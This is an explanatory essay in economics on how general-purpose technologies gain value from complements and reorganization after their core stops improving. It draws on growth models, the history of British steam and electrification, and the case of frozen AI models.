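# How much value general-purpose technologies gain from complementary innovation once their core stops improving

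## What it means for a core technology to stop improving

A general-purpose technology is used across many sectors of the economy, has room to improve, and prompts further invention in those sectors. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples, and economists now often add artificial intelligence. Much of such a technology's value comes from what people invent or rearrange to go with it, such as factory floors laid out for electric motors or programs written for new processors. If the technology stopped improving, that work could continue for a while. The question is how long the technology's value would keep rising, and by how much.

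The question matters in practice because a pause on training more capable AI models would leave the existing models in use. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI in business, said in a 2025 year-end interview with Knowledge at Wharton that if AI development stopped that day, there would still be ten years of disruption "as we figure stuff out". He gave no calculation for the ten years and did not separate the spread of AI to new users from better use by existing users, two processes that can last for very different lengths of time.

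### Core and complement

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the concept of a general-purpose technology its standard form in 1995. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies*, list the three traits from that work: the technology spreads to most sectors, it improves over time and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent. They add that most technologies have each trait to some degree, so no sharp line divides general-purpose technologies from the rest. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worried that the concept was being applied too broadly, since other economists' lists already ranged from the waterwheel to the laser. *AI and the Economy*, a 2026 paper, finds that AI has all three traits.

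Taken literally, the second trait rules out the question, because a technology that has stopped improving no longer fits the definition. Richard Lipsey and two co-authors avoid this problem with a definition, quoted in Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, in which such a technology "initially has much scope for improvement" and only later comes into wide use. The end of improvement is then a late stage in the technology's life. In the account that Crafts takes from this literature, the technology's effect on growth fades once its scope for improvement runs out, but all the accumulated gain remains even if that effect fades to zero.

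The core is the general-purpose technology itself. A complement is anything that raises the core's value when used with it, whether a machine, a program, a building layout, a skill or a way of organizing work. On the early railways, the steam engine was the core, and better track, brakes and signals were complements that let companies run faster and more frequent trains. With electricity, the core is the motor and its power supply. A typical complement is the single-storey factory that David and Wright describe, where every machine has its own motor and managers can place machines in the order of the work. Arranging machines this way is an example of reorganization, which means changing layout, tasks, staffing or management to suit the core without changing the core.

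In computing, the core is the processor, and its complements include business practices as well as software. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told MIT News in 2009 that some manufacturers had used computers to rethink production, change their links to suppliers and eliminate inventory. In all the companies he had looked at, such changes cost more than the technology. Bresnahan and Yin call this kind of invention by users "coinvention" and describe it as sustained experimentation, which partly explains why it takes years.

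For AI the core is the trained model. Its weights, the numbers that developers set in training, determine how it behaves, and a frozen model is one whose weights no longer change. Its complements include scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and checks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a small example of a complement in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Nearly a year after the first "thinking" models came out, hardly anyone was using them. Then OpenAI built an automatic model switcher into ChatGPT, and their use jumped. (The switcher arrived together with a new model, GPT-5, so the example is not a clean one.)

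What a historical case seems to prove can depend on which parts of the technology are counted as the core. High-pressure steam engines, for example, needed much better boilers. The boiler is better treated as part of the core, since there is no steam power without one, and so better boilers were improvements in the core. Counting them as complements would make it look as if nineteenth-century steam gained its value from complements after the core had stalled. By the reasoning that puts boilers in the core, cheaper electricity from a central power station is also a core improvement, even for a factory owner who never replaces a motor.

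### Performance, price and the number in use

A core technology's performance, price, and number of units in use can each stop changing while the others continue to change. Performance is what one unit does under the same conditions, such as the power an engine gets from a ton of coal, the speed of a processor, or the quality of a model's answer to the same prompt with the same tools. A fixed core is one whose performance has stopped improving. Its price and the number of units in use may or may not still be changing, which has to be determined case by case.

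The number of steam engines in Britain grew in the early nineteenth century, even though steam power got no cheaper and engine performance changed little. By Crafts's estimates, a horsepower of steam cost a Manchester-type textile mill the same per year in 1800 and in 1830, while the steam horsepower installed across Britain rose more than fourfold.

Freezing an AI model fixes only its performance. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them at little cost, so the number of copies at work depends on the supply of chips and electricity. The price of running the model can also fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes the recent fall in AI prices to cheaper hardware, stronger competition and better algorithms. It estimates that algorithms, the largest factor in 2024 and 2025, cut prices about threefold per year. Not all of that would carry over to a frozen model, because the estimate measures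 price relative to performance, which can also fall when a new, smaller model matches an older, larger one. Cheaper chips, thinner profit margins and more efficient software for running the same weights would presumably still lower the price.

Jovanovic and Rousseau measure a technology's improvement largely by the fall in its price, and a buyer with a fixed budget may not care much whether a machine gets better or cheaper. By this measure, a frozen model whose price halves every year would count as improving. A fixed core is therefore a weaker test of the value of complements when its price is falling than when its price is constant, because the falling price accounts for some of the rise in value around it.

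Running time is a borderline case. A user can let a model work longer, or collect twenty answers and keep the best, without changing the weights. The extra running time is best seen as using more of the same core, and the software that picks the best answer is scaffolding. A frozen model may therefore complete a task in December that it failed in January, although its performance, in the strict sense, is the same.

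### More users, more uses, more value per use

Value is what users gain from the core minus the costs of using it, whether or not a market transaction is involved. In the same interview, Brynjolfsson gave the example of recorded music. Its share of GDP appeared to be shrinking even though people were listening to more of it than ever, because many downloads were free.

The total can rise because more users have the core, because each user finds more uses for it, or because each use yields more. The spread to more users is diffusion, and it is distinct from any rise in what each user gets. As a formula:

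V = N × u × v

where V is the total value per year, N the number of users, u the number of uses per user and v the average value of one use.

Suppose a supplier rents out a single design of electric motor, and its power, efficiency and rent never change. In the first year, 100 workshops have one motor each. Each workshop uses its motor for two jobs, and each job brings in $500 a year after costs, so the motors are worth 100 × 2 × $500 = $100,000 a year. Ten years later, 200 workshops have one. Someone has invented a grinding attachment, which gives every workshop a third job for its motor in the afternoon, when it used to stand idle. Owners have also rearranged their machines so that work passes straight from one to the next, which raises what each job brings in to $750 a year. The motors are now worth 200 × 3 × $750 = $450,000 a year. This is 4.5 times the original value with the same motor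 design, because diffusion multiplied the value by 2, the new use by 1.5 and reorganization by 1.5.

Those ratios are the same whatever order the changes come in, but the dollar amounts depend on the order. The better layout would have added $50,000 a year if it had come first. It adds $150,000 when it comes last, because by then there are twice as many workshops and three jobs in each. The dollar amount a historian credits to "reorganization" therefore partly reflects when it happened.

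If the supplier in the example had stopped at 100 motors, the new use and the better layout would still have raised the total to $225,000, half the total with diffusion. Diffusion is limited by the number of workshops, so in a district with 250 it can add only another quarter. New uses and better layouts have no such obvious limit, though owners will probably find the most profitable ones early.

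Real data seldom separate improvements in the core from other sources of growth. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz et al., 2026) uses OpenAI's records to track the volume of text and code produced by ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies. Volume grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that were already customers in June 2025. If the starting volume is 1, existing customers grew to roughly 4 and new customers added the other 3, so about half of the growth came from existing customers. But growth within a firm combines the effects of newly active employees, new tasks and longer answers, and the volume of output is a poor measure of its value. OpenAI also released new models during those months, so the core was not fixed.

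### How productivity statistics record the gains

Economists usually look for such gains in productivity statistics, which divide them between capital deepening and total factor productivity. Capital deepening is a rise in capital per worker. Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs, and its growth is the part of output growth that added labour and capital do not explain. If the number of workers in the district stays the same, the extra 100 motors count as capital deepening, while the gain from the better floor plan counts as growth in total factor productivity. The spread of an unchanged core technology can therefore raise output per worker for years while total factor productivity changes little.

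Intangible investment is spending on assets without physical form, such as new processes, training and software. Suppose that designing and building the new layout costs each workshop $1,500. The layout adds $250 to each of three jobs a year, or $750 in total, so it pays for itself in two years. Much of this kind of spending never enters national accounts as investment, even when it creates a lasting asset. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) show that official figures then understate productivity growth while firms are building these assets and overstate it later, when firms benefit from them. They call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Goldman Sachs estimated that each dollar of computing and telecom hardware required at least $1.70 of intangible investment (Fortune, 2026).

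### Why the famous cases are hard to read

In most of the well-known episodes, the core was improving at the same time as its complements. The electrification of American factories is the most cited example of gains from reorganization, and David and Wright attribute much of the delay in reorganizing to old plants that were still too serviceable to replace. But they also report that power stations became much more efficient between 1910 and 1920, and that electricity rates fell substantially in real terms. Industrial wages rose sharply in the same years, as mass immigration from Europe ended, which gave employers another reason to reorganize. A factory owner who rebuilt in 1925 was responding to all of these changes, so we can't tell from productivity figures alone how much of the gain would have come with 1910 electricity at 1910 prices.

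Crafts (2004), in the journal version of *Steam as a general purpose technology*, concludes that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and realized its potential only with high-pressure engines after 1850. The complementary innovations may therefore have depended on a better core. Computing is the least helpful case for studying a core that has stopped improving, because its price fell at least 100 times faster than that of electricity, by Jovanovic and Rousseau's estimate.

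An improving core also affects when people invest in complements. Jovanovic and Rousseau could not say why computers spread more slowly than electricity had, but one explanation they consider is that rapidly falling prices made it sensible to wait. A business that expects a better machine next year may put off rebuilding around this year's. If so, complements might arrive sooner once everyone knows the core has stopped improving, and past delays would overstate how long they take. The opposite is also possible, if firms rebuild only because they expect the core to keep improving.

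The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases in which the core actually stopped improving, and these cases are less famous. The table sorts the main cases by how closely each meets that condition.

| Core | Case | What stood still | What still changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | New software on old computers | The hardware, which the tester holds constant | The software |
| Fixed | Technologies that a standard or a physical limit holds in place | Performance | Price and number in use |
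| Fixed | AI models with unchanged weights | Performance of the model itself | Scaffolding, price of running, number of copies |
| Nearly fixed | Steam in British textile mills, 1800–1830 | Cost per horsepower and, for the most part, engine performance | Number of engines; engines in Cornish mines also improved |
| Improving | Steam in Britain after 1830 | Nothing | Fuel economy, price and number in use |
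| Improving | Electric power in American factories, about 1910–1930 | Nothing | Efficiency of supply, price and number in use |
| Improving | Computers since the 1970s | Nothing | Performance, price and number in use, all very fast |

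## What economic theory predicts when the core is fixed

The standard economic model of a core and its complements predicts that once the core stops improving, value rises to a limit and stays there. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg presented the model in *General purpose technologies 'Engines of growth'?* (1992), the working paper that preceded their 1995 article. Other economists have built models in which growth can continue much longer. The limit therefore depends on assumptions, mainly about how quickly the return to further complements falls.

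### The ceiling

In the model, one industry supplies the core, whose quality is z. Many other sectors use the core, and each chooses a level T for its own complements, paying more for a higher level. For a workshop, z would be the quality of the electric motor, and T would be how well the machines and floor plan suit it.

The key condition is that a better core raises the return to improving complements. If Π(z, T) is what a sector earns before it pays for its complements, the condition is

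∂²Π / ∂z∂T > 0

which means that a little more T adds more to earnings when z is high. A stronger motor, for instance, makes it more worthwhile to design a heavier machine for it to drive.

Improvements in the core and its complements encourage each other. When the core's quality, z, rises, the sectors that use it improve their own technology, T. They then want more of the core, which gives its supplier a reason to raise z again. If the core is the motor, bakers can even gain from a better printing press, provided that printers' extra demand for motors leads the supplier to improve them. But the supplier and the users each collect only part of the gain from their inventions, so both invent less than would be best for everyone. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this "too little, too late" innovation and expect it wherever the two sides deal only through arm's-length sales.

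Holding z constant breaks this loop. Suppose that a sector's yearly earnings, in millions of dollars after it has paid for its complements, are

2z√T − T

The first term is what the core and complements bring in together, and the second is what the complements cost. With z = 1 and T = 0.04, the sector earns 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.36, and another dollar spent on complements brings in about $5. At T = 0.25 it brings in $2, and at T = 1 it brings in only the dollar it costs, so the sector stops adding complements and growth ends. The sector then earns 1, about 2.8 times as much as at the start.

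With a core of quality z, the sector earns the most when T is z², and its earnings are then also z². A core of quality 2 therefore has an earnings ceiling of 4. If the core's quality jumped from 1 to 2 after the sector had reached the earlier ceiling of 1, earnings would rise immediately to 3 with the old complements, then climb to 4 as the sector improved them.

The figure of 2.8 depends on the starting point. A sector that had already reached T = 0.25 when the core stopped improving would earn 0.75 and could gain only another third. The remaining gain therefore depends on how far complements lag behind the core when it stops. Most of the gain also comes early. A sector that starts at T = 0.04 and reaches T = 0.36, little more than a third of its best level of spending, earns 0.84 and has captured three quarters of the available gain. Someone watching its earnings might think it had reached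 its ceiling well before it did.

The ceiling assumes that the core's price is fixed as well as its performance. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a lower price leads a sector to use more of the core. An improvement in complements then adds value across more units, so the sector's best T rises, and the ceiling rises with it. The ceiling also applies to one sector at a time. If new sectors can still adopt the core, total value keeps rising as they do so, even after the early users have stopped gaining.

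### Why the climb can take a long time

The arithmetic so far assumes that a sector can simply choose T. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998), by Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg, instead models an economy that must first invent specialized inputs called components. Components for one core do not work with the next, so each new core starts with almost none.

A typical cycle, as Petsas (2003), in *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth*, explains it, has two phases. In the first, firms go on producing with the old core while researchers develop components for the new one. Output falls, because workers have moved from production to research. In the second phase, firms switch to the new core and output rises as further components appear. (This differs from the productivity J-curve, in which the early slump is partly an error of measurement.)

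In a simple numerical case of the model, the output from a given quantity of inputs is proportional to the core's quality times the number of its components. An old core of quality 1 with 60 components gives 60 units. A new core of quality 1.5 matches that output at 40 components (1.5 × 40 = 60) and adds to it only beyond that point. At 80 components it gives 120 units, twice as much as the old core, with no change in its own quality. A core that stops improving soon after it arrives can therefore still gain nearly all of its value later, from new components.

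This growth also ends, because more components divide the same market and each new one earns less than the last, until the next is no longer worth its cost. Petsas reports that long-run growth in this model is zero without a new general-purpose technology.

Sectors also adopt a general-purpose technology at different times. According to Helpman and Trajtenberg's history, which Petsas recounts, hearing-aid makers were the first to adopt the transistor, followed by the radio and computer industries, then car makers, then telecommunications. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg 1996), each sector's adoption sets off its own two-phase cycle. Once every sector has adopted, they all resume research, and a "second wave" of growth follows. Growth around an unchanged core can therefore pick up again after diffusion is complete, and a count of users would not show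 this.

The early slump is the weaker part of this theory. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey object that the first models of this type assume that only one general-purpose technology exists at a time and that everyone can foresee its value over its whole life. In a later model by Carlaw and Lipsey, where several such technologies overlap and nobody can predict their course, the arrival of a new one has no consistent effect on output or productivity growth. But the need to build components before a core becomes productive, which makes the climb slow, does not depend on those assumptions.

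Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave another reason for delay in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990). They studied manufacturers adopting flexible machines, short production runs, small inventories and frequent product changes, and showed that each can raise the return to the others. A firm that adopts only one may therefore lose money, even if adopting them all would be very profitable.

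Suppose a factory earns $100,000 a year with its old methods. With flexible machines alone it would earn $90,000, because long production runs don't use their flexibility. With short runs alone it would also earn $90,000, because the old machines take hours to reset. With both it would earn $130,000. A manager who tries one change at a time will reject each and conclude that the factory is already at its best, even though making both changes together would add $30,000 a year.

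An improving core can get a factory past this point by accident. If a better motor added $15,000 to the earnings of flexible machines, those machines alone would bring in $105,000, the manager would buy them, and short runs would then be profitable too. With a fixed core at a constant price, the manager has to find the full combination by planning, copying a rival or luck. Some gains may therefore come decades after the core has stopped improving, and some firms may never get them. Plant records are better evidence than any model for how quickly real factories learned new layouts.

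### Growth from new combinations

The economist Martin Weitzman made the strongest theoretical case against a ceiling on gains from complementary innovation in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He compared invention to plant breeding, in which a research station crosses existing varieties to get better ones. If new ideas are crosses between old ones, the number of possible ideas grows much faster than the number of existing ideas. Doubling the number of existing ideas from 100 to 200 raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 19,900.

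Growth would become faster than exponential if every promising pair turned into something useful for free. In practice someone has to develop and test each one. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate Weitzman's equation for this step:

new useful ideas = H × π(R / H)

Here H is the number of new combinations, R is total spending on research and development, and π is the probability that a combination proves useful, which rises with the money spent on it. As ideas accumulate, H outgrows R and the spending per combination shrinks. When that spending is very small, the chance of success is nearly proportional to it, so doubling R yields about twice as many useful ideas, however large H is. The cost of one more useful idea approaches a constant. Useful ideas raise output, part of the output pays for more research, and growth can continue at a steady rate indefinitely.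 Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited by our capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, since potential ideas are abundant.

Weitzman assumed that society always spends a constant share of its output on research. Tsur and Zemel let people choose how much to spend, and find that some economies stop growing even though they never run out of combinations. Growth lasts only if r, the long-run return on capital, is higher than ρ, the rate at which people discount the future. The economy also has to start with enough capital. The long-run growth rate is then

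g = (r − ρ) / σ

where σ measures how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption even over time.

With r at 5%, ρ at 3% and σ equal to 2, output grows by 1% a year. If capital earns a third of all income, the economy spends about 13% of its income on research to achieve this. If research became harder, so that a dollar bought only a third as much success as before, Tsur and Zemel's formula implies that r would fall to 2.4%. That is below ρ, so the economy would stagnate. So even in the most favourable theory, growth by recombination depends on ideas staying cheap enough to develop.

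Weitzman's model does not hold the core fixed. Its stock of ideas can include better motors and replacements for them, as well as better uses for motors. Applying his result to a fixed core means also assuming that ideas for complements alone would stay as valuable as ideas in general have been. Recombination certainly happens around existing technology. Teng, an economist at Yale, gives the example of programmers who build new applications from reusable libraries, but also asks whether recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas and slows progress.

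### What decides between a ceiling and continued growth

The models make different assumptions about the return to the next complement. In the square-root example, another dollar spent on complements brings in $5, then $2, then $1, and growth stops there because the return has fallen to the cost. If earnings were instead 2zT − T, with T in place of its square root, every dollar spent on complements would bring in 2z dollars, no matter how many had already been spent. With z = 1, each dollar spent would earn a profit of one dollar, and the sector would never have a reason to stop.

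One thing that can keep returns from falling is help from other complements. Bekar and colleagues criticize the early models for treating all of a core's components as substitutes for one another, when many in fact raise each other's value, as the assembly line, just-in-time inventories and factory robots did. A small extension of the earlier example shows how much this can matter. Take two sectors that use the same core, with z = 1 and a constant price, and suppose that each sector's complements make the core more useful to the other. For each sector, replace z in the formula with

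1 + k√T*

where T* is the level of complements in the other sector and k is the strength of the link.

With k = 0 there is no link, and each sector stops at earnings of 1, as before. With k = 0.5, an improvement in one sector makes further improvement worthwhile in the other, but each round is half the size of the last. Both sectors stop at T = 4 and earn 4 each, the same as they would have earned from a core of twice the quality. With k = 1 the rounds no longer shrink, and there is no ceiling. Moderate links therefore raise the ceiling a great deal without removing it. Growth around a fixed core can continue only if the links are strong enough to fully offset the falling return within each sector.

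The chance of finding an exceptionally good combination also matters. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) treats each combination as a random draw from a distribution of possible values, and only the best draw so far counts. If values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the best of a thousand draws averages about 7.5 and the best of a million about 14.4, so a thousand times as many draws does not quite double the best value. Jones proves that growth can still be exponential, provided that the number of draws rises as fast as the number of possible combinations, which is very fast.

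His theorem links progress to the shape of the upper tail of the distribution of combinations' values. If those values have an absolute maximum, no number of trials can exceed it. A fixed core will often impose such a maximum, because no arrangement of machines can get more work out of a motor than its power allows. Bekar and colleagues make the related point that many applications of general-purpose technologies cannot work at all without them, so no amount of another input makes up for a lack of electricity. Where the core is such a bottleneck, its capacity limits the gains from better complements. Installing more motors would relieve the bottleneck, so a core with fixed performance limits those gains much more strictly if the number of units in use is also fixed.

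Two further models reach opposite results because they make different assumptions. In Petsas's model, unlike the earlier models he describes, long-run growth is positive even without a new general-purpose technology. Firms race to improve their products, and each success moves an industry one step up a quality ladder that has no top. When Carlaw and Lipsey ran their model with no new general-purpose technologies, the existing ones kept gaining efficiency and applied research continued, but both met diminishing returns, and growth slowed and eventually stopped. This is a more generous test than a fixed core, since the core was still improving. Neither result is evidence about the world, because the endless ladder and the diminishing returns are built into the models.

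If the core is fixed in performance, price and number, a ceiling on value seems the better starting assumption. Value can grow without end only if returns never fall, or if links between complements are strong enough to offset the fall completely, and a limited core makes both harder to sustain. The ceiling may not be close, because missing components, bundles that firms must adopt whole, and links between sectors can all put it far above what users earn when the core stops improving.

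### Waiting for a better version

The models above mostly leave out users' expectations. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976, in an essay reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983), that whether a firm adopts a technology depends on the improvements it expects. A firm that delays adoption may look irrational only to someone who assumes that the technology will stay the same. Paul David, in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, concluded that government policy to speed up innovation can slow adoption, because buyers fear that new equipment will soon be obsolete.

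*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes a model by Balcer and Lippman in which the announcement of a new discovery can delay adoption of the current technology, even when everyone knows what the current one is worth. In other models in the survey, the option to wait has a value of its own. A firm that can adopt only once should then hold out for more than an ordinary profit, because adopting now means giving up the chance of something better.

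Hoppe's survey also describes a historical case that may fit. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964. By 1980 it accounted for 80% of American steel capacity. The economist Ulrich Doraszelski argues that firms may have been waiting for the technology to mature, although doubts about whether it worked could also explain the delay. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, tested Rosenberg's argument on data about user firms and found support for it.

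Once the core stops improving, firms have no reason to put off complementary investments until a better version arrives. Suppose that rebuilding a factory around the present core costs $100,000 and brings in $20,000 a year. At 10% interest, that income is worth $200,000, so rebuilding now gains the firm $100,000. If a core that is 50% better is due next year at the same price, rebuilding then would bring in $30,000 a year and gain the firm $200,000, which is worth about $182,000 today. A firm that can afford to rebuild only once will therefore wait. If the core has stopped improving for good, waiting gains nothing, and the firm rebuilds at once.

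A second firm would earn only $9,000 a year from the present core. That income would be worth $90,000, less than the cost of rebuilding, so the firm does not rebuild now. With the better core it would have earned $13,500 a year and rebuilt the year after, but because of the halt it never rebuilds. A permanent halt thus leads firms that can already profit to adopt sooner and keeps the others from ever adopting. David points out more generally that some firms would rationally stay out even if information about a new technology were free and instant, because their costs, products and scale differ. More of these firms adopt as the technology improves, but this stops once the technology is fixed if its price also stays constant.

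A halt in core improvement can weaken or strengthen the incentive to invent complements. Suppose an inventor could spend $1 million on a program that would earn $80,000 a year with the present core. At 10% interest the program is worth $800,000, so it is a bad investment. If the inventor expects a better core to raise its earnings to $120,000 a year after two years, it is worth about $1.13 million, and the inventor goes ahead. A halt would stop this project. But this reasoning applies only if the program will still run on the next core. Helpman and Trajtenberg assume instead that components become useless when firms switch to a new core. A halt removes the main threat to investment in complements of that kind, so more of them become worth building.

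Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger, because that depends on how many complements carry over from one version of the core to the next, and this differs between technologies. Software often runs on a faster processor of the same family, while a boiler fitting made for one engine may be useless on the next.

All of this assumes that people believe the halt is permanent. If they expect improvement to resume, they again have a reason to wait, and they might well expect that in a pause on AI training. The first firm in the example would still wait if it expected the better core in five years. It would rebuild at once only if it expected the halt to last more than about seven years.

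## Growth accounting for steam, electricity and computers

Theory suggests that complementary innovation raises the value of a technology with a fixed core towards a ceiling, but it doesn't establish how high that ceiling is. Economic historians have measured what steam, electricity and computers each added to national productivity, mostly by growth accounting. One case they cover, British steam from 1800 to 1830, comes close to having a fixed core.

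### How growth accounting credits one technology

Growth accounting splits the growth of output into the parts that come from more capital, more labour and higher total factor productivity. In 2000 the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel used a version that singles out computers, software and telecom equipment. Crafts applied the same version to steam. For output per worker, the formula is

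g(Y/L) = s₁ g(K₁/L) + s₂ g(K₂/L) + w₁ g(A₁) + w₂ g(A₂)

Here g is annual growth, Y is output and L is labour. K₁ is steam capital and K₂ is all other capital, and s₁ and s₂ are their shares of national income. A₁ and A₂ are total factor productivity in supplying steam power and in the rest of the economy, and w₁ and w₂ are those sectors' sizes relative to GDP. Steam's contribution is the first term plus the third.

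The first term, capital deepening, weights engines by their income because, in competitive markets, an engine earns its owner roughly what it adds to output. The third term is the gain from cheaper steam, which Crafts estimated from the fall in users' costs.

His example runs from 1870 to 1910. In constant prices, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0, a saving of £3.9. Britain had 9.659 million steam horsepower by the end of the period, so the total saving was £37.67 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, this adds 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. Capital deepening added another 0.09 points a year (2.2% × 3.9%), because engines accounted for about 2.2% of national income and steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Stationary engines therefore contributed 0.14 points a year in total.

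The two steam terms correspond fairly well to diffusion and to improvement of the core. They capture complements much less well, because the gain from a better floor plan goes into the last term, along with every unrelated improvement in the economy. When a technology raises productivity elsewhere without earning its suppliers anything, economists call the gain a spillover. Crafts did not try to estimate spillovers from steam.

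### The plateau of 1800–1830

Steam came closest to having a fixed core between 1800 and 1830, when the cost of steam power in British textile mills plateaued. A horsepower cost a typical Lancashire mill £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, counting coal, labour, depreciation and interest, while the steam power installed in Britain rose from 35,000 to 165,000 horsepower.

| Period | Yearly cost of a horsepower, start to end | Growth of steam power per worker | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
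|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–30 | £20.4 to £20.4 | 3.9% | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | £20.4 to £13.4 | 4.2% | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | £13.4 to £8.0 | 5.2% | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | £8.0 to £4.0 | 3.9% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The last four columns give Crafts's estimates of how many percentage points steam added to annual growth in British labour productivity. During the plateau, stationary engines added about 0.02 points a year, or roughly half a per cent over the thirty years. Within industry, where the engines were, capital deepening alone added about 0.09 points a year.

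Steam contributed little to productivity growth in 1800–30 because engines earned only about 0.4% of national income, even though steam power per worker grew as fast as it did in 1870–1910, when its cost halved. A technology whose core has stopped improving can evidently keep spreading for thirty years at a constant price, at least when it starts from a low base. How much this adds to national productivity depends on how much of the economy the technology has already reached.

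Low-pressure steam had not spread widely. Water power remained cheaper for many activities, and in 1830 waterwheels still supplied as much power as steam engines. Crafts attributes steam's slow spread to its cost. The plateau therefore reflects a core that stopped improving before it was good enough for most of its eventual users, and one that stopped later might do much better.

### Was the core really fixed?

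Prices in general fell between 1800 and 1830, so an unchanged £20.4 means that steam became more expensive relative to other things. Taken literally, the figures imply that total factor productivity in steam power fell by 0.6% a year, which would have raised its real cost by about a fifth. In his 2003 working paper, Crafts used this fall as the lower limit and 1.2% annual growth, the rate over the next two decades, as the upper limit. In the published version, he assumed no change in Lancashire. The choice makes little difference, because even at the upper limit steam would contribute only about 0.03 points a year.

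A bigger worry is that the records are incomplete between 1800, when James Watt's patent expired, and 1838, when the first returns under the Factory Acts came in. This gap covers the whole plateau. An earlier estimate for these decades, from *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002), was 0.008 points, less than half the later figure, mainly because Crafts assumed that engines earned a smaller share of income. The contribution is tiny in every estimate, but its exact size is uncertain.

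Engines did improve in Cornwall. Copper and tin mines there burned coal shipped from Wales, so their owners cared a great deal about fuel. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how Watt's patent had held back improvement until 1800. The patent was broad, and Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton refused to license it to other engineers, which obstructed Jonathan Hornblower, who had built a new type of engine in 1781.

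After the patent lapsed, the mine owners enjoyed the end of the royalties and neglected their engines for about a decade. Then, in 1811, a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the design and performance of each engine, so that everyone could see which ones did best. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine in Cornwall and left others free to copy it. Engineers rated these engines by their "duty", the pounds of water an engine could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. According to an 1844 treatise that Nuvolari quotes, improvements made since 1821 had raised the average duty from 28 million to more than 50 million, and that of the best engines from 47 million to more than 100 million.

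Steam technology therefore still had room to improve. The core stopped improving in Lancashire's mills for commercial reasons. Mill owners did not adopt the Cornish engine because their coal was cheap, the engine would have cost more to install, and spinning needed reliable power. Their decision hardly changes the national figures, since Cornish engines made up only 5 to 10% of steam power. By the early 1830s these engines were saving about £84,300 worth of coal a year, which Crafts finds added 0.001 points a year to growth.

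Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, set an upper limit on spillovers by crediting steam with all the growth in total factor productivity in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860. The limit was 0.22 points a year, more than ten times the contribution he later measured for the plateau. But the historian Nick von Tunzelmann found that the famous textile inventions of the period were originally developed for other sources of power. He thought that any important textile inventions steam did lead to came late, between 1847 and 1860. On this evidence, complements added little to the value of low-pressure engines, and most of the growth in their value came from diffusion.

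### What high pressure changed

High-pressure engines became worthwhile in textile mills after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Watt's engine had burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. High-pressure engines burned 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century, and the best burned 2 by the early twentieth. In 1850–70, stationary engines added 0.12 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, six times as much as during the plateau. Half of this came from additional engines and half from cheaper steam. Including railways raises the total to 0.38 points, and including steamships as well raises it to 0.41.

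The figure for railways combines the core technology with its complements. Total factor productivity on the railways grew by 3.5% a year in 1850–70, but this growth came from better track, brakes and signals as well as better locomotives, and the accounts do not separate them. A technology's contribution can also shrink quickly once it has spread. Railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year in 1850–70 but by only 0.4% a year after that, because the main lines already existed. The railways' contribution fell from 0.26 percentage points to 0.07, even though locomotives were still improving.

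At sea, engine performance determined which uses of steam were possible. Early steamships carried so much coal that they had little room for cargo, especially on long voyages. In 1870 steam voyages were still profitable only up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s engines burned much less coal and cheap steel had made hulls lighter, so steamships could serve the Far East at a profit. Steel was a complement, but better hulls alone might not have made those routes profitable with the engines of 1850.

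One of the largest suspected spillovers from steam also came from a better engine. The Corliss engine, an American design with better valves, ran more smoothly and used less fuel than its predecessors. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg's *A General Purpose Technology at Work* used data on the location of Corliss engines and waterwheels in the United States. It found that the engine helped industry move from rural rivers to large cities, where firms gained from being close to one another. Growth accounts leave these gains out of steam's share. But because the gains followed from a better engine, they are weak evidence of what users could have done with the old one.

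The long delay before steam brought large economic gains is therefore a poor guide to how long reorganization takes, because most of that time passed before the engine itself had improved enough. Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years from Watt's engine, compared with about 40 years for electricity from the first commercial power stations. IMF (2025) cites his work on steam and gives two reasons for such delays: steam-powered sectors were small at first, and reorganizing an economy takes time. Crafts himself stresses that engineers took a long time to understand what steam could do, when science was still primitive.

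### Steam after 1870

Growth in Britain's industrial output per worker fell from 1.5% a year in 1831–71 to 0.8% in 1871–1911. Some economists have argued that it slowed because Britain had finished applying steam to industry and electricity was not yet ready to take over.

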